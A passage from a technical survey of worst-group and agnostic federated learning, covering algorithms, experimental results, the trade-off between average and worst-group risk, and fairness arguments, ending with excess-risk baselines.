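4. The phone returns its new parameters $\theta_k$, its total weight $\beta_k=\sum_g\alpha_gn_{k,g}$, and the counts and loss totals from step 2.
5. The server averages the parameters with weights $\beta_k$. It then computes each cluster's average loss, $L_g=\sum_kL_{k,g}/\sum_kn_{k,g}$, multiplies $q_g$ by $\exp(\eta_qL_g)$ and rescales the weights to sum to one.

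Suppose two clusters have equal weights and supply an average of 900 and 100 examples per round. Their scales are then 1/1,800 and 1/200. A phone with 20 examples from the small cluster has a total weight of 0.1, nine times that of a phone with 20 examples from the large one. Each cluster has half the influence on the new model.

| Direction | Contents | Numbers sent |
|---|---|---|
| Server to phone | Parameters, scales | $d+m$ |
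| Phone to server | Parameters, total weight, counts, loss totals | $d+2m+1$ |

For a model with $d$ = 1,000,000 parameters and three clusters, this method adds ten numbers to the two million exchanged in federated averaging. The server needs only sums over phones, so it can use secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that hides the individual terms. This keeps each phone's cluster hidden from the server, whereas a direct implementation of Stochastic-AFL would reveal it.

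With a single local gradient step, the new model moves along the gradient of $\sum_gq_gL_g$, as long as the round's counts are close to their recent averages. With longer local training this holds only approximately, and Ro and colleagues give no convergence proof. They also set a cluster's loss to zero in any round where it has no examples, which lowers its weight relative to the others. With their step size of 0.005 and losses near 4, each missed round lowers that relative weight by about 2%.

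### A live run on Spanish keyboards

Ro and colleagues trained next-word prediction models on Stack Overflow posts in simulation and on Spanish text typed on real phones. The table gives perplexities (lower is better). The middle column is for a model trained only on the cluster where the pooled model had the highest perplexity.

| Cluster | Pooled data | Hardest cluster only | AgnosticFedAvg |
|---|---|---|---|
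| Stack Overflow answers | 53.1 | 52.9 | 51.9 |
| Stack Overflow questions | 43.4 | 64.2 | 52.7 |
| Spanish, Argentina | 56.0 | 55.0 | 53.4 |
| Spanish, other Latin American countries | 50.5 | 62.2 | 60.6 |
| Spanish, United States | 44.2 | 52.8 | 52.2 |

On Stack Overflow, the highest perplexity fell only from 53.1 to 52.7, while perplexity on questions rose by 9.3. On the phones, the highest perplexity rose from 56.0 to 60.6, so the method failed by its own criterion. A working minimax algorithm would have moved weight to the other Latin American countries once they became the worst cluster. Instead, the results are close to those of training on Argentina alone, which suggests that most of the weight stayed on Argentina.

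The regions rank differently by accuracy. The pooled model did best in Argentina, where it predicted 11.9% of words correctly, compared with 11.3% in the other countries and 10.5% in the United States. AgnosticFedAvg raised accuracy in Argentina to 12.3% but lowered it to 10.2% in the other countries and 9.6% in the United States.

A smaller test on handwriting went better. Accuracy rose from 82.6% to 85.7% for high-school students and fell from 86.3% to 84.9% for census workers, so the lower of the two accuracies rose by 2.3 points.

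The keyboard experiment used worst-case training on a live network, but Ro and colleagues do not report deploying the resulting model. The 2026 studies discussed below used public datasets or simulators.

### When local training drifts apart

The two risks from the section on group DRO, $R_1=\theta^2$ and $R_2=4(1-\theta)^2$, can serve as the losses of two clients. The larger loss is smallest at $\theta=2/3$, which also minimizes the average loss with weights 2/3 and 1/3. If each client takes one gradient step before the server averages with these weights, training settles at 2/3. If each takes ten steps of size 0.1, the clients nearly reach their own optima, 0 and 1, and the weighted average settles at 0.36. The second client's loss there is 1.64, compared with 0.44 at 2/3.

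Updating the weights would fix this example because it has only one parameter, which equal losses are enough to determine. A network with millions of parameters has many settings that make the losses equal, and drift can lead to a poor one.

*Distributionally Robust Federated Averaging* (DRFA; Deng, Kamani and Mahdavi, 2020) keeps the local steps but updates the client weights less often. The server draws clients with probabilities equal to their weights, lets each take several steps, and averages the results. Each client also saves its parameters at one step that the server picked at random. The server averages these saved copies and sends the averaged model to a second, uniformly drawn set of clients, which return their losses on it. The server then uses these losses to make one larger weight update instead of an update at every local step.

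DRFA doesn't remove the drift itself. Sun and Wei (2022), in *A Communication-efficient Algorithm with Linear Convergence for Federated Minimax Learning*, show that local minimax training with a constant step size generally stops at the wrong point, even when clients compute exact gradients. Their algorithm, FedGDA-GT, corrects every local step. Clients first send their gradients at the shared parameters $\theta$, and the server returns the average. At local parameters $\theta'$, client $k$ then moves against

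$$\nabla f_k(\theta')-\nabla f_k(\theta)+\nabla f(\theta)$$

where $f_k$ is its own objective and $f$ is the average. At the start of the round, the first two terms cancel and every client moves in the shared direction. The weights get the same correction, with the sign reversed because they maximise.

FedGDA-GT needs on the order of $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ rounds, each with two exchanges, to come within $\varepsilon$ of the solution. The proof requires the objective to be strongly concave in the weights $q$, meaning that it curves downwards everywhere. The plain agnostic loss is linear in $q$, so it doesn't meet this condition, though a skewness penalty like that of Mohri and colleagues would add the curvature. The proof also requires strong convexity in $\theta$, which neural networks lack. Every client takes part in every round.

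### Fewer rounds and smaller messages

For non-convex models, the theoretical number of rounds grows quickly with the number of clients. *Communication-Efficient Agnostic Federated Learning via Faster Convergence and Compression* (Bai, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports a bound of order $m^2/\varepsilon^8$ for DRFA without local steps, where $m$ is now the number of clients and $\varepsilon$ measures how far the model is from a stationary point. Local steps add a term of order $1/\varepsilon^{12}$.

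Bai and colleagues' algorithm, AFL-BR, lowers the bound to $(\log m)^2/\varepsilon^8$. Every client sends a gradient and a loss in each round, and the server updates the weights exponentially, as in group DRO. But it also resets all the weights to $1/m$ every $\sqrt T$ rounds, where $T$ is the total number of rounds. The worst client changes as the model improves, and without a reset, a client whose weight has shrunk to almost nothing could take a long time to regain influence.

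With 1,000 clients, $m^2$ is a million and $(\log m)^2$ is about 48. But halving $\varepsilon$ multiplies the bound by 256. In experiments on handwriting from 20 to 1,000 writers, AFL-BR and DRFA needed similar numbers of rounds for 20 and 50 writers, and AFL-BR needed fewer for 100 or more.

A second algorithm, AFL-COM, also compresses the messages in both directions. A client sends only some coordinates of its gradient, stores the rest and adds them to the next round's gradient. The server sends each client its weight, and the client multiplies its gradient by that weight before compressing it. The weights change between rounds, so if the client stored the unsent coordinates unweighted, it would later send them with the wrong weight.

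One version keeps the largest 30% of the coordinates and must also send their positions. For a million parameters, the message is about 49% of the size of a full one. The other keeps a random 10%. The server and clients generate the same random positions, so these don't need to be sent and the message is 10% of the full size. On Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten categories), Bai and colleagues report that both versions have worst-client accuracy comparable to AFL-BR's. They used only ten clients, all of which took part in every round, so these results apply to cross-silo networks.

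### Clients that seldom report

Rahimi and Kalogerias designed FedeRage for a server that doesn't know how often each client takes part. It minimises a mixture of the average loss and the conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), which is the average over the worst share $\alpha$ of the data:

$$(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb E[\ell]+\gamma\,\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha[\ell]$$

Each client keeps one extra number, a loss threshold. If a batch's loss reaches the threshold, the client multiplies the gradient by $(1-\gamma)+\gamma/\alpha$ and raises the threshold. Otherwise it multiplies the gradient by $1-\gamma$ and lowers the threshold. The adjustments balance when a share $\alpha$ of the batches is above the threshold. With $\gamma=0.5$ and $\alpha=0.1$, the two factors are 5.5 and 0.5. The server takes plain averages of the parameters and thresholds it receives.

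Rahimi and Kalogerias use "client drift" for the combined effect of different data and unequal participation. FedeRage counters it by giving hard batches more weight. Unlike FedGDA-GT, it does not correct the local steps. They tested it on three image datasets split among 30 clients, with each client holding at most two classes. Three clients reported per round, and the three with the rarest classes seldom did. They report that FedeRage beat federated averaging and two methods for handling different client data, FedProx and SCAFFOLD, on all three datasets. When all clients were equally likely to report, SCAFFOLD had a slightly higher average accuracy than FedeRage on two of the datasets. The comparison does not include AFL.

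A client's participation still limits how much weight the objective can give it. If a client supplies 0.1% of the updates and $\alpha$ is 0.1, its share of the CVaR term can't exceed 1%.

*First-Order Softmax Weighted Switching Gradient Method for Distributed Stochastic Minimax Optimization* (Luo, Upadhyay and colleagues, 2026) avoids stored weights because those of absent clients go out of date. In each round, participating client $k$ gets a weight proportional to $\exp(\alpha\hat R_k)$, where $\alpha$ now controls how sharply the weights favor clients with higher losses. Clients with nearly equal losses get nearly equal weights, so a little noise doesn't shift all the weight from one client to another.

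The method also handles a limit that every client must meet, such as a safety budget. Each client sends its loss and a number that is positive if the client violates the limit. If a weighted average of the violations is small enough, the clients train to reduce the loss. Otherwise they train to reduce the violations, with the most weight on the largest ones. The server sends each client one extra bit to indicate which of the two to reduce.

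Luo and colleagues' guarantee for partial participation assumes that the worst client has company. For some $\sigma$, at least 10% of clients must have losses within $0.1\sigma$ of the largest, at least 20% within $0.2\sigma$, and so on. Sampling then adds at most

$$\frac{4\sigma\ln(32/\delta)}{n\,|\ln(1-r)|}$$

to the error, where $n$ is the number of clients, $r$ is the share that reports and $\delta$ is the allowed probability of failure. With 1,000 clients and $\delta=0.05$, this is $0.25\sigma$ if 100 report per round. If ten report, it is $2.6\sigma$, more than the largest possible difference between clients, so the bound says nothing. And if a single client in 1,000 is worse than all the rest by some margin, $\sigma$ must be at least 1,000 times that margin. A lone badly served client is therefore the case that sampling protects least.

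### From the average to the maximum

The fair-allocation paper by Li and colleagues, whose AFL experiments appear in the previous section, proposes q-fair federated learning. The "q" is an exponent, written $a$ below because $q$ stands for mixture weights:

$$\min_\theta\sum_k\frac{n_k}{n}\,\frac{\hat R_k(\theta)^{a+1}}{a+1}$$

The gradient of this objective weights each client's gradient by $\frac{n_k}{n}\hat R_k^{\,a}$. Setting $a=0$ gives the ordinary average, and as $a$ grows, the solution approaches that of the worst-client objective. For two equally large clients with losses of 0.2 and 1.0, the client with the higher loss gets 50% of the weight at $a=0$, 83% at $a=1$ and 96% at $a=2$. Each client can compute its factor from its current loss, so the server doesn't need to store weights. Li and colleagues report that the method reduced the variance of accuracy across clients by 45% on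 average over four datasets, while average accuracy stayed about the same.

A later comparison in *CRAFT* (Wang, Liu and Thuerey, 2026) is less favourable. It split two image datasets among 1,000 clients, with 10 taking part per round on FEMNIST, a handwriting dataset, and 100 on CIFAR-10. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Method | FEMNIST, mean | FEMNIST, worst 10% | CIFAR-10, mean | CIFAR-10, worst 10% |
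|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federated averaging | 57.0 | 30.5 | 35.6 | 1.5 |
| AFL | 54.8 | 30.1 | 29.4 | 0.0 |
| q-fair | 55.5 | 29.8 | 35.2 | 1.9 |
| Averaging with server momentum | 65.5 | 40.8 | 46.3 | 4.0 |
| CRAFT | 70.6 | 47.4 | 80.6 | 47.9 |

Neither fairness objective clearly helped the worst clients. Momentum, which carries part of each update over to the next round and isn't designed for fairness, helped them more. CRAFT searches for the update closest to the previous round's direction that also agrees with every participating client's update. Wang and colleagues tuned the competing methods themselves, and the low averages suggest that several of these models were far from fully trained. When models are undertrained, better optimisation may help the worst client more than a different objective.

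### A perfect score for a useless model

Client-level results also depend on the test data. Naseer, Azhar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Perplexity Predicts Protection* that a client may hold examples of only one class. A model that always predicts that class scores an F1 of 1.0 on the client's held-out data, even though it has not learned to tell classes apart.

They instead test each client's model on the full test set and average F1 over the classes that the client holds. With four equally common classes, the constant model still finds every example of its class, but three quarters of its predictions are wrong, so its F1 falls to 0.4. This measure is better if the client may encounter other classes later, but if it never will, the constant model is sufficient. The flaw matters most when each client has its own model, since a shared model can't always predict one class for one client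 and a different class for another.

Naseer and colleagues used this measure in 313 runs that fine-tuned pretrained language models by federated averaging. The runs used LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original parameters fixed. They divided 20,000 examples among ten clients, and in the most uneven splits the client with the least data had about 20 for training. They compared three pretrained models with a small convolutional network on three text datasets, and later added a fourth pretrained model on one of the datasets. The worst client's F1 was higher with the pretrained model in nine of the ten comparisons, by up to 0.208, but the confidence interval for the difference included zero in six of the ten.

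The gains were largest for models that already predicted the task's text well. Across the nine original pairs of model and dataset, the rank correlation between perplexity and gain was −0.87. Naseer and colleagues found this pattern after their preregistered measure missed its threshold. They then made a prediction for the fourth model before its runs, and the prediction held.

This reverses a result from earlier in the year. In *When More Parameters Hurt*, Naseer and Shoaib (2026) found that the gap between average and worst-client accuracy was 50.1 points for a pretrained model and 32.2 for the small network. That study used one random split and gave the small network five local passes per round and the pretrained model one. The later study used five splits, the same number of local passes for both models, and the new measure.

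Naseer and colleagues also tried Ditto, which trains a personal model for each client and pulls it towards the shared model. Ditto closed only 4–12% of the gap between the score of clients that train alone and the score of federated averaging. On the clients' own held-out data, the figures were 0%, −22% and 23%. These last figures are mostly noise, because a client with 20 training examples has only two or three test examples under their split.

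### One bad client

The largest of many noisy estimates is usually too high. If 100 clients all have a true error rate of 20% and each measures it on 25 examples, the worst one will typically appear to have an error rate of about 40%. A worst-client objective then gives extra weight to whichever client had an unlucky sample.

Bad labels do more lasting damage. In the two-client example of the previous section, a client with coin-flip labels pulled the worst-client solution to a prediction of 0.5. It would do the same among 100 equally large clients, even if the other 99 were good clients whose label is always 1. Averaging gives a prediction of 0.995 and a loss of 0.005 on the good clients. The worst-client objective raises their loss to 0.69, which is no better than guessing.

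A dishonest client can gain weight just by overstating its loss, because the server relies on the losses that clients report. If 100 clients start with equal weights and one reports a loss of 10 while the others report 0.2, a single exponential update with step size 0.5 gives that client 58% of the total weight. Secure aggregation makes this harder to detect, since the server can't inspect individual reports.

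Capping each client's weight at ten times its share of the data limits the harm, because the client with random labels then gets at most 10% of the weight. At that limit, the prediction is 0.95 and the loss on the good clients is 0.05. Softmax and q-fair weights smooth out small errors, but they have no such cap, so a client that reports a large enough loss still gets nearly all the weight.

Who applies the bound also matters. In FedeRage, clients weight their own gradients, and a dishonest one can ignore the rule and send any parameters. Rahimi and Kalogerias varied participation and class mix in their experiments, but not label quality or client honesty. A server that sets the weights itself can enforce a cap, but the cap applies equally to a small client with good data that the model has neglected, because a high loss alone doesn't distinguish that client from one with random labels.

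## What the average gives up for the worst group

Even when clients are honest and labels are correct, a single model may be unable to perform well on two groups at once. In that case, lowering the worst group's risk raises the risk for other groups, and usually the average risk too.

### The frontier of group risks

Each parameter setting $\theta$ gives a list of group risks, $(R_1(\theta),\dots,R_m(\theta))$. *Maximin Relative Improvement* (Han, Banerjee and Sun, 2026) calls the set of these lists the feasible risk set. One list dominates another if it is at least as low for every group and lower for at least one. The lists that no other list dominates form the Pareto frontier, where one group's risk can fall only if another's rises. *Minimax Pareto Fairness* (Martinez, Bertran and Sapiro, 2020) describes a model on the frontier as doing "no unnecessary harm".

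Suppose a model must predict the same number $c$ for everyone. The right answer is 0 for group A, which is 90% of the data, and 1 for group B, which is the other 10%. Under squared loss, the risks are

$$R_A=c^2,\qquad R_B=(1-c)^2,\qquad 0.9R_A+0.1R_B=0.09+(c-0.1)^2$$

Every $c$ from 0 to 1 is on the frontier. Any value outside that range is dominated. For example, $c=-0.1$ has the same risk on A as $c=0.1$, but a risk of 1.21 on B instead of 0.81. ERM gives $c=0.1$ and the minimax objective gives $c=0.5$.

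| $c$ | Risk on A | Risk on B | Average risk | Rise in average per unit off B's risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (ERM) | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.13 | 0.29 |
| 0.4 | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.18 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 (minimax) | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.80 |

The last column shows how much the average risk rises per unit reduction in B's risk at each point. It starts at zero because the average is flat at its minimum, so the first improvements for B barely raise the average. Moving from 0.1 to 0.2 lowers B's risk by 0.17 and raises the average by 0.01. Moving from 0.4 to 0.5 lowers B's risk by only 0.11 and raises the average by 0.07.

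If B has weight $q$ in training, the best prediction is $c=q$, so reweighting can reach the whole frontier here. Martinez and colleagues prove the same for any convex class of models with convex risks. They count neural networks as convex because a large enough network can approximate the average of two networks' outputs, but a network of fixed size may not be able to. Diana, Gill and colleagues (2020), in *Minimax Group Fairness*, allow a random choice between models, which fills any gaps between the group errors that single models can achieve. For example, if the model above had to answer 0 or 1 and the loss counted mistakes, the minimax solution would be a coin flip, which would raise the average error from 10% to 50%.

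The minimax point need not give the groups equal risks. *Inference for an Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (2024) uses the distinction in *Algorithm Design* (2021) between group-balanced and group-skewed inputs. With group-balanced inputs, each of the two groups has a lower risk than the other under its own best model, so the minimax point is where the frontier crosses the line of equal risks. With group-skewed inputs, one group has the higher risk even under its own best model, so that model is the minimax point and the risks there are unequal.

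The minimax objective also does not distinguish between models that tie on the worst risk, and such ties can be common. *Pessimistic Evaluation* (2024) found that 83% of the systems entered in one search-engine contest tied when judged by their worst case. Leximin breaks ties by comparing the second-worst results, then the third-worst if those also tie, and so on. Diana and colleagues instead choose the tied model with the lowest average error.

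### When the trade-off disappears

With unlimited data and no restriction on the form of the model, Martinez and colleagues show that the best prediction for group weights $q_g$ is

$$h(y\mid x)=\frac{\sum_g q_g\,p(x\mid g)\,p(y\mid x,g)}{\sum_g q_g\,p(x\mid g)}$$

This averages the groups' own best predictions, giving a group more weight at inputs that are common in it. The weights don't matter if $p(y\mid x,g)$ is the same for every group, because the groups' best predictions are then the same. They also don't matter if $x$ reveals the group, because only one term in each sum is then above zero. In either case, the frontier is a single point that is best for every group.

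The constant prediction fails both conditions, because the groups need different answers and have identical inputs. Suppose the model also sees a yes-or-no signal that identifies the group correctly with some probability:

| Signal correct | ERM, average risk | ERM, worst risk | Minimax, both risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (no information) | 0.09 | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| 90% | 0.055 | 0.32 | 0.09 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

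With the 90% signal, the minimax solution raises average risk by 0.035, compared with 0.16 without it. In *When do Minimax-fair Learning and Empirical Risk Minimization Coincide?*, Singh, Kleindessner and colleagues (2023) prove that ERM and minimax training have the same worst-group performance if the model class is expressive enough and the features reveal the group.

Waterbirds nearly meets these conditions, since a picture shows both the bird and the background. Yet average accuracy was still 3.5 points lower with Sagawa and colleagues' tuned group DRO than with ERM. That loss must come mostly from limited data and imperfect features, so better training could in principle remove it.

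Training a separate model for each group would also remove the trade-off. *Lexicographically Fair Learning* (2021) lists the drawbacks: the groups must not overlap, a small group's model can't learn from a larger group's data, and the system must use each person's group when it makes a prediction. Diana and colleagues note that using protected attributes this way is illegal in credit and insurance.

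### Objectives between the average and the maximum

Many objectives choose a point between ERM and the minimax solution. In the constant-prediction example, each of these gives $c=0.3$:

| Objective | Setting |
|---|---|
| Cap on B's mixture weight | 30% |
| Chi-squared penalty on the weights | strength 0.09 |
| KL penalty on the weights | strength 0.30 |
| Conditional value at risk (CVaR) | worst third of the examples |
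| Cap on every group's risk | 0.49 |

Both penalties here pull the weights towards the groups' shares of the data. The chi-squared one is Mohri and colleagues' skewness penalty. At $c=0.3$, B's risk is 0.36 above the average, so with $\mu=0.09$ their formula gives B a weight of $0.1\times(1+0.36/0.18)=0.3$. The best prediction for that weight is again $c=0.3$, so this is an equilibrium of the game. The strength of a penalty depends on the units of the loss, so multiplying the loss by ten requires a penalty ten times as strong, while a cap on the weights can stay the same.

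CVaR, the average loss over the worst examples, needs no group labels, and FedeRage uses it too. It works in this example because every member of B has a higher loss than every member of A, so the worst third of the data contains all of B, which makes up 30% of that third. In real data the groups' losses overlap, and the worst third mixes hard and mislabelled examples from every group. Yang and colleagues tested CVaR without group labels on 12 datasets. Its worst-group accuracy averaged 57.8%, compared with 59.9% for ERM, and on MultiNLI it was 18 points below ERM's.

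Diana and colleagues minimise the average risk while keeping every group's risk below a cap $\gamma$. Their algorithm gives group $g$ the weight $\frac{n_g}{n}+\lambda_g$, where $\lambda_g$ starts at zero. In each round it fits a model to the weighted data, then raises $\lambda_g$ if the group's risk is above $\gamma$ and lowers it if the risk is below $\gamma$, but never below zero. With $\gamma=0.49$ in the example, $\lambda_B$ settles at 0.29, the exchange rate in the first table. The final $\lambda_B$ therefore also shows how much the average risk would rise, per unit, for a small further tightening of the cap.

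Training can instead minimise the worst-group loss while limiting how much the average loss may rise. *Equitable System-Prompt Selection via Constrained Mixed-Strategy GroupDRO* (2026) applies this to language models, which operators steer with a standing instruction called a system prompt. The method chooses how often to use each of several prompts. It minimises the worst loss over 72 combinations of quality measure and user group, while keeping the mean loss on development data within 0.5% of that achieved by selecting for the average. Both average and worst-case quality improved over the unmodified system for all five models tested. In such a case, most of the trade-off occurs where improving the worst-case loss barely changes the average.

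### How large the cost is

The drop in average performance varies widely between datasets. Martinez and colleagues predicted from clinical notes whether intensive-care patients would die. They formed eight groups based on age, ethnicity and outcome, ranging from 0.4% to 57% of the data. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Training | Average | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 89.5 | 19.0 |
| Equal sampling of groups | 79.4 | 66.8 |
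| Minimax | 76.2 | 72.6 |

Equal sampling gained 4.7 points for the worst group per point of average accuracy lost. Going from equal sampling to minimax gained only 1.8 points per point lost. As in the example, each further point for the worst group took a larger loss in average accuracy. On the census dataset Adult, with men and women as groups, minimax training changed little. A minimax logistic regression raised accuracy for men, the worse-served group, from 80.5% to 81.0% and lowered it for women from 92.3% to 91.9%. These changes are about the size of the variation between runs.

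More recent work still finds a trade-off between average and worst-group accuracy. In one test on CivilComments, *Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets* (2026) reports an average accuracy of 85.6% and a worst-group accuracy of 42.5% for group DRO. The paper's own method, which also guards against contaminated data, scored 82.9% and 48.5%. It gained six points for the worst group but lost 2.7 on average, so neither method is better on both measures.

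### When other measures get worse

A model can also improve in worst-group accuracy while getting worse on other measures that matter to its users. Yang and colleagues trained over 10,000 models with 20 algorithms. Models with higher worst-group accuracy had higher average accuracy when every group counted equally, but lower worst-case precision (precision is the share of a model's predictions of a class that are correct).

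Suppose that 50 of 1,000 patients are ill. One model finds 25 of them and wrongly flags 10 healthy patients. Another finds 45 and wrongly flags 95. If the groups are the ill and the healthy, the second model raises worst-group accuracy from 50% to 90%, but precision falls from 71% to 32% because even a 10% error rate in the large healthy group produces many false alarms. The second model may be acceptable if flagged patients get a cheap follow-up test, but not if they get a risky operation.

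Training for the worst group can also worsen calibration, the agreement between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies. If $c$ is the predicted probability that the answer is 1, ERM's value of 0.1 matches the pooled data, while the minimax value of 0.5 is five times too high. Delzer and Bender saw a related effect on a synthetic dataset of squares. The original network misclassified nearly all the minority examples. Group DRO corrected about half of them but lowered the network's confidence and accuracy on the majority groups.

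For some measures, the minimax objective is useless by itself. For example, a model that never predicts "positive" has a false positive rate of zero in every group. Diana and colleagues therefore capped this rate in every group and minimised overall error on COMPAS, a set of arrest records from Florida used to predict reoffending. With no cap, the highest rate in any group was about 37%. A cap of zero gave an overall error of 44%, while a cap of 5% gave 39%. These figures are for the training data.

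### Collecting data instead of reweighting

Extra examples from a weak group can help without changing the objective. *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (2025) distinguishes the weight a planner gives a group's errors from the amount of data on that group. An organisation can oversample a group to estimate its needs better and still count each person equally. More data reduces the error that comes from estimation but does not move the frontier. In the constant-prediction example, a million more records from B would change nothing unless they also changed B's weight, whereas a new measurement that told the groups apart would help both.

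Pan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization*, ask which groups to collect data from. They model image features as Gaussian, calculate how accuracy on a balanced test set depends on each group's share of the training data, and follow the gradient of that function. Full balance is unnecessary in their model. It gives 92.1% accuracy, and the best tenth of the mixtures they tried, many of them unbalanced, reach at least 91.8%.

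On four image and text datasets, following the gradient improved accuracy faster than moving towards balance, but the experiments used starting mixtures chosen because the theory predicted a large difference there. On a synthetic version of Waterbirds, oversampling to the calculated mixture gave a worst-group accuracy of 54.1%, compared with 36.6% for oversampling to full balance. The undersampling comparison is unusable because the printed worst-group accuracy of the balanced version (83.7%) is higher than its average over the groups (77.7%), which is impossible.

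### Should the worst-off group come first?

Diana and colleagues defend minimax training mainly against the rival view that fairness requires equal error rates. If all groups have the same error rate, that rate is at least as high as the minimax model's worst, so no group does better than it would under the minimax model. On COMPAS, their minimax model had error rates between 29.5% and 32.5%, while a method that equalised the rates raised all of them to 38–39%. They argue that raising every group's error rate is hard to justify where nearly everyone affected is disadvantaged, as when a model predicts which children are at risk of harm at home.

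Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, call such a result levelling down. In cancer screening, it would mean missing more cancers in the group the model had served best, with no benefit to anyone else. An egalitarian can reply that minimax training may leave a privileged group far ahead, as *Macro Ethics Principles for Responsible AI Systems* (2022) points out. Martinez and colleagues let policymakers decide whether to equalise the groups afterwards by worsening predictions for the better-served ones.

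The case against the average is weaker. Rawls argued that people who did not know their place in society would choose the arrangement whose worst outcome was best. John Harsanyi attacked this principle as a basis for morality in 1975, and the constant-prediction example gives his objection some support. Somebody with a 10% chance of belonging to B expects a loss of 0.09 under ERM and 0.25 under the minimax model, so preferring the minimax model means ignoring the odds. *Algorithms and Analysis for Optimizing Robust Objectives in Fair Machine Learning* (2024) defends the principle as a response to real uncertainty. That defence fits agnostic federated learning, where nobody knows the future mixture. It is less convincing for a hospital that knows its patients well, and if B's share is sure to stay below 30%, it justifies guarding only against shares up to 30%.

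Rawls's principle also gives only limited support to training for the worst-performing group. *Navigating Fairness Measures and Trade-Offs* (2023) notes that the principle concerns people's absolute level of welfare and gives way to equality of opportunity when the two conflict. A classifier's loss is at best a rough measure of welfare, and a group's average loss is a poor guide to the losses of its worst-served members.

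The intermediate objectives also have moral counterparts. Prioritarians give extra but finite weight to the worst-off, and *Distributive Justice as the Foundational Premise of Fair ML* (2022) describes maximin as the extreme case where that weight is infinite. Sufficientarians want everyone to reach a minimum level, which corresponds to Diana and colleagues' cap on each group's risk. Mittelstadt and colleagues similarly recommend a minimum acceptable rate for every group. In the example, a cap of 0.49 gives B most of the available improvement with a quarter of the full increase in average risk. That is a strong practical argument for a threshold, provided somebody can justify where to set it.

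In all these positions, a unit of loss matters equally in every group. Han and colleagues dispute this, and Konti, Tschand and colleagues (2026) warn in *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness* that raw losses can direct training towards groups that are simply hard to predict.

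## Judging each group against its own achievable loss

A group can have a high loss because the model fits it poorly, or because no model could do much better, as when its labels are noisy or its inputs lack the information needed to predict them. Group DRO responds to the total loss, including the part no model could remove, so it can focus training on a group whose loss can hardly be reduced.

In the constant-prediction example, suppose that group B's answers scatter around 1 with a variance of 2, while group A's are still all 0. The risks become

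$$R_A=c^2,\qquad R_B=(1-c)^2+2$$

No prediction brings B's risk below 2, and A's risk is at most 1 for any $c$ from 0 to 1. So B is always the worst group, and the minimax solution is the best prediction for B alone.

| Objective | $c$ | Risk on A | Risk on B | Average risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.1 | 0.01 | 2.81 | 0.29 |
| Largest risk | 1.0 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 1.10 |
| Largest excess risk | 0.5 | 0.25 | 2.25 | 0.45 |

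Compared with $c=0.5$, the minimax prediction lowers B's risk by 11% and quadruples A's. In general, noise with variance $s$ moves the minimax prediction from 0.5 to $(1+s)/2$ until it reaches 1 at $s=1$, beyond which A has no influence on the model.

### Subtracting what no model can remove

The last row of the table uses excess risk, which is a group's risk minus the lowest risk that any allowed parameters achieve on that group:

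$$\min_\theta\max_g\big\{R_g(\theta)-R_g^*\big\},\qquad R_g^*=\min_{\theta'}R_g(\theta')$$

Here $R_A^*=0$ and $R_B^*=2$, so the excess risks are $c^2$ and $(1-c)^2$, and the solution is the same as without noise. The ERM solution doesn't change, because subtracting a constant from each group's risk only shifts the average risk by a constant.

*Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift* (Agarwal and Zhang, 2022) calls the excess risk "regret". In its example, one distribution always gives 0.1, the other gives 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the model must predict either 0.3 or 0.6. The largest risk is slightly lower for 0.6 (0.26 against 0.29), although 0.3 is closer to the two means overall. The largest regret is 0.21 for 0.6 and only 0.03 for 0.3.

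The same correction helps with the client whose coin-flip labels pulled the prediction for 99 good clients down to 0.5. Subtracting that client's unavoidable loss of $\log 2$ moves the prediction to 0.8 and cuts the good clients' loss from 0.69 to 0.22. A dishonest client could still regain weight by understating its unavoidable loss.

Worst-group excess risk is one case of the objective $\max_g\{R_g-r_g\}$, where the $r_g$ are constants that Arjovsky and colleagues call environment baselines. Setting them all to zero gives group DRO. If each $r_g$ is instead the variance of the group's labels, minimising the objective maximises the smallest amount of variance that the model explains in any group. The label variance is the loss of the best constant prediction, so it equals $R_g^*$ in the example above. When inputs are informative in only some groups, this baseline can mislead, because a group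 whose inputs explain nothing remains the worst group however good the model is.

### The algorithm and its guarantee

Agarwal and Zhang first fit a separate model to each group and record its loss, $\hat R_g^*$. They then alternate between fitting a shared model to the weighted data and multiplying each weight by $\exp(\eta(\hat R_g-\hat R_g^*))$. Suppose two groups have losses of 0.2 and 1.0, as in the earlier examples, and baselines of 0.05 and 0.95. Group DRO would move weight to the second group, but the excess losses are 0.15 and 0.05, so this rule moves it to the first.

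Their guarantee covers test distributions that reweight the training data. Applied to groups, it limits the gap between the trained model's largest regret and the lowest possible value to order $1/\sqrt{n_{\min}}$, where $n_{\min}$ is the size of the smallest group and the constant depends on the complexity of the model class. The limit shrinks to order $1/n_{\min}$ for squared loss and a convex class of models, provided that one model is nearly the best for every group. With the 56 waterbirds on land as the smallest group, these rates are 0.13 and 0.018 before constants.

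Worst-case raw risk cannot in general converge at the faster rate, because label noise makes a model's measured loss fluctuate. Much of that fluctuation cancels when two models are compared on the same examples. The guarantee is also of little use if the groups need very different predictions, since even the lowest possible regret is then large.

### Estimating the baseline

*Efficient Algorithms for Empirical Group Distributionally Robust Optimization and Beyond* (2024) defines $\hat R_g^*$ as the lowest achievable loss on the group's training data. For a network large enough to fit every training example, this is about zero, so the excess loss nearly equals the raw loss. The baseline then has to come from held-out data.

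Konti and colleagues estimate it by nested cross-validation, for medical data in which a group consists of patients who had the same tests. For each group:

1. Split the training patients into parts and set one part aside.
2. Choose a type of model by a second cross-validation on the remaining patients, then train it on all of them.
3. Measure its loss on the part set aside, repeat for every part and average the results.
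4. Subtract a margin for sampling error, which is larger for smaller groups, without going below zero.

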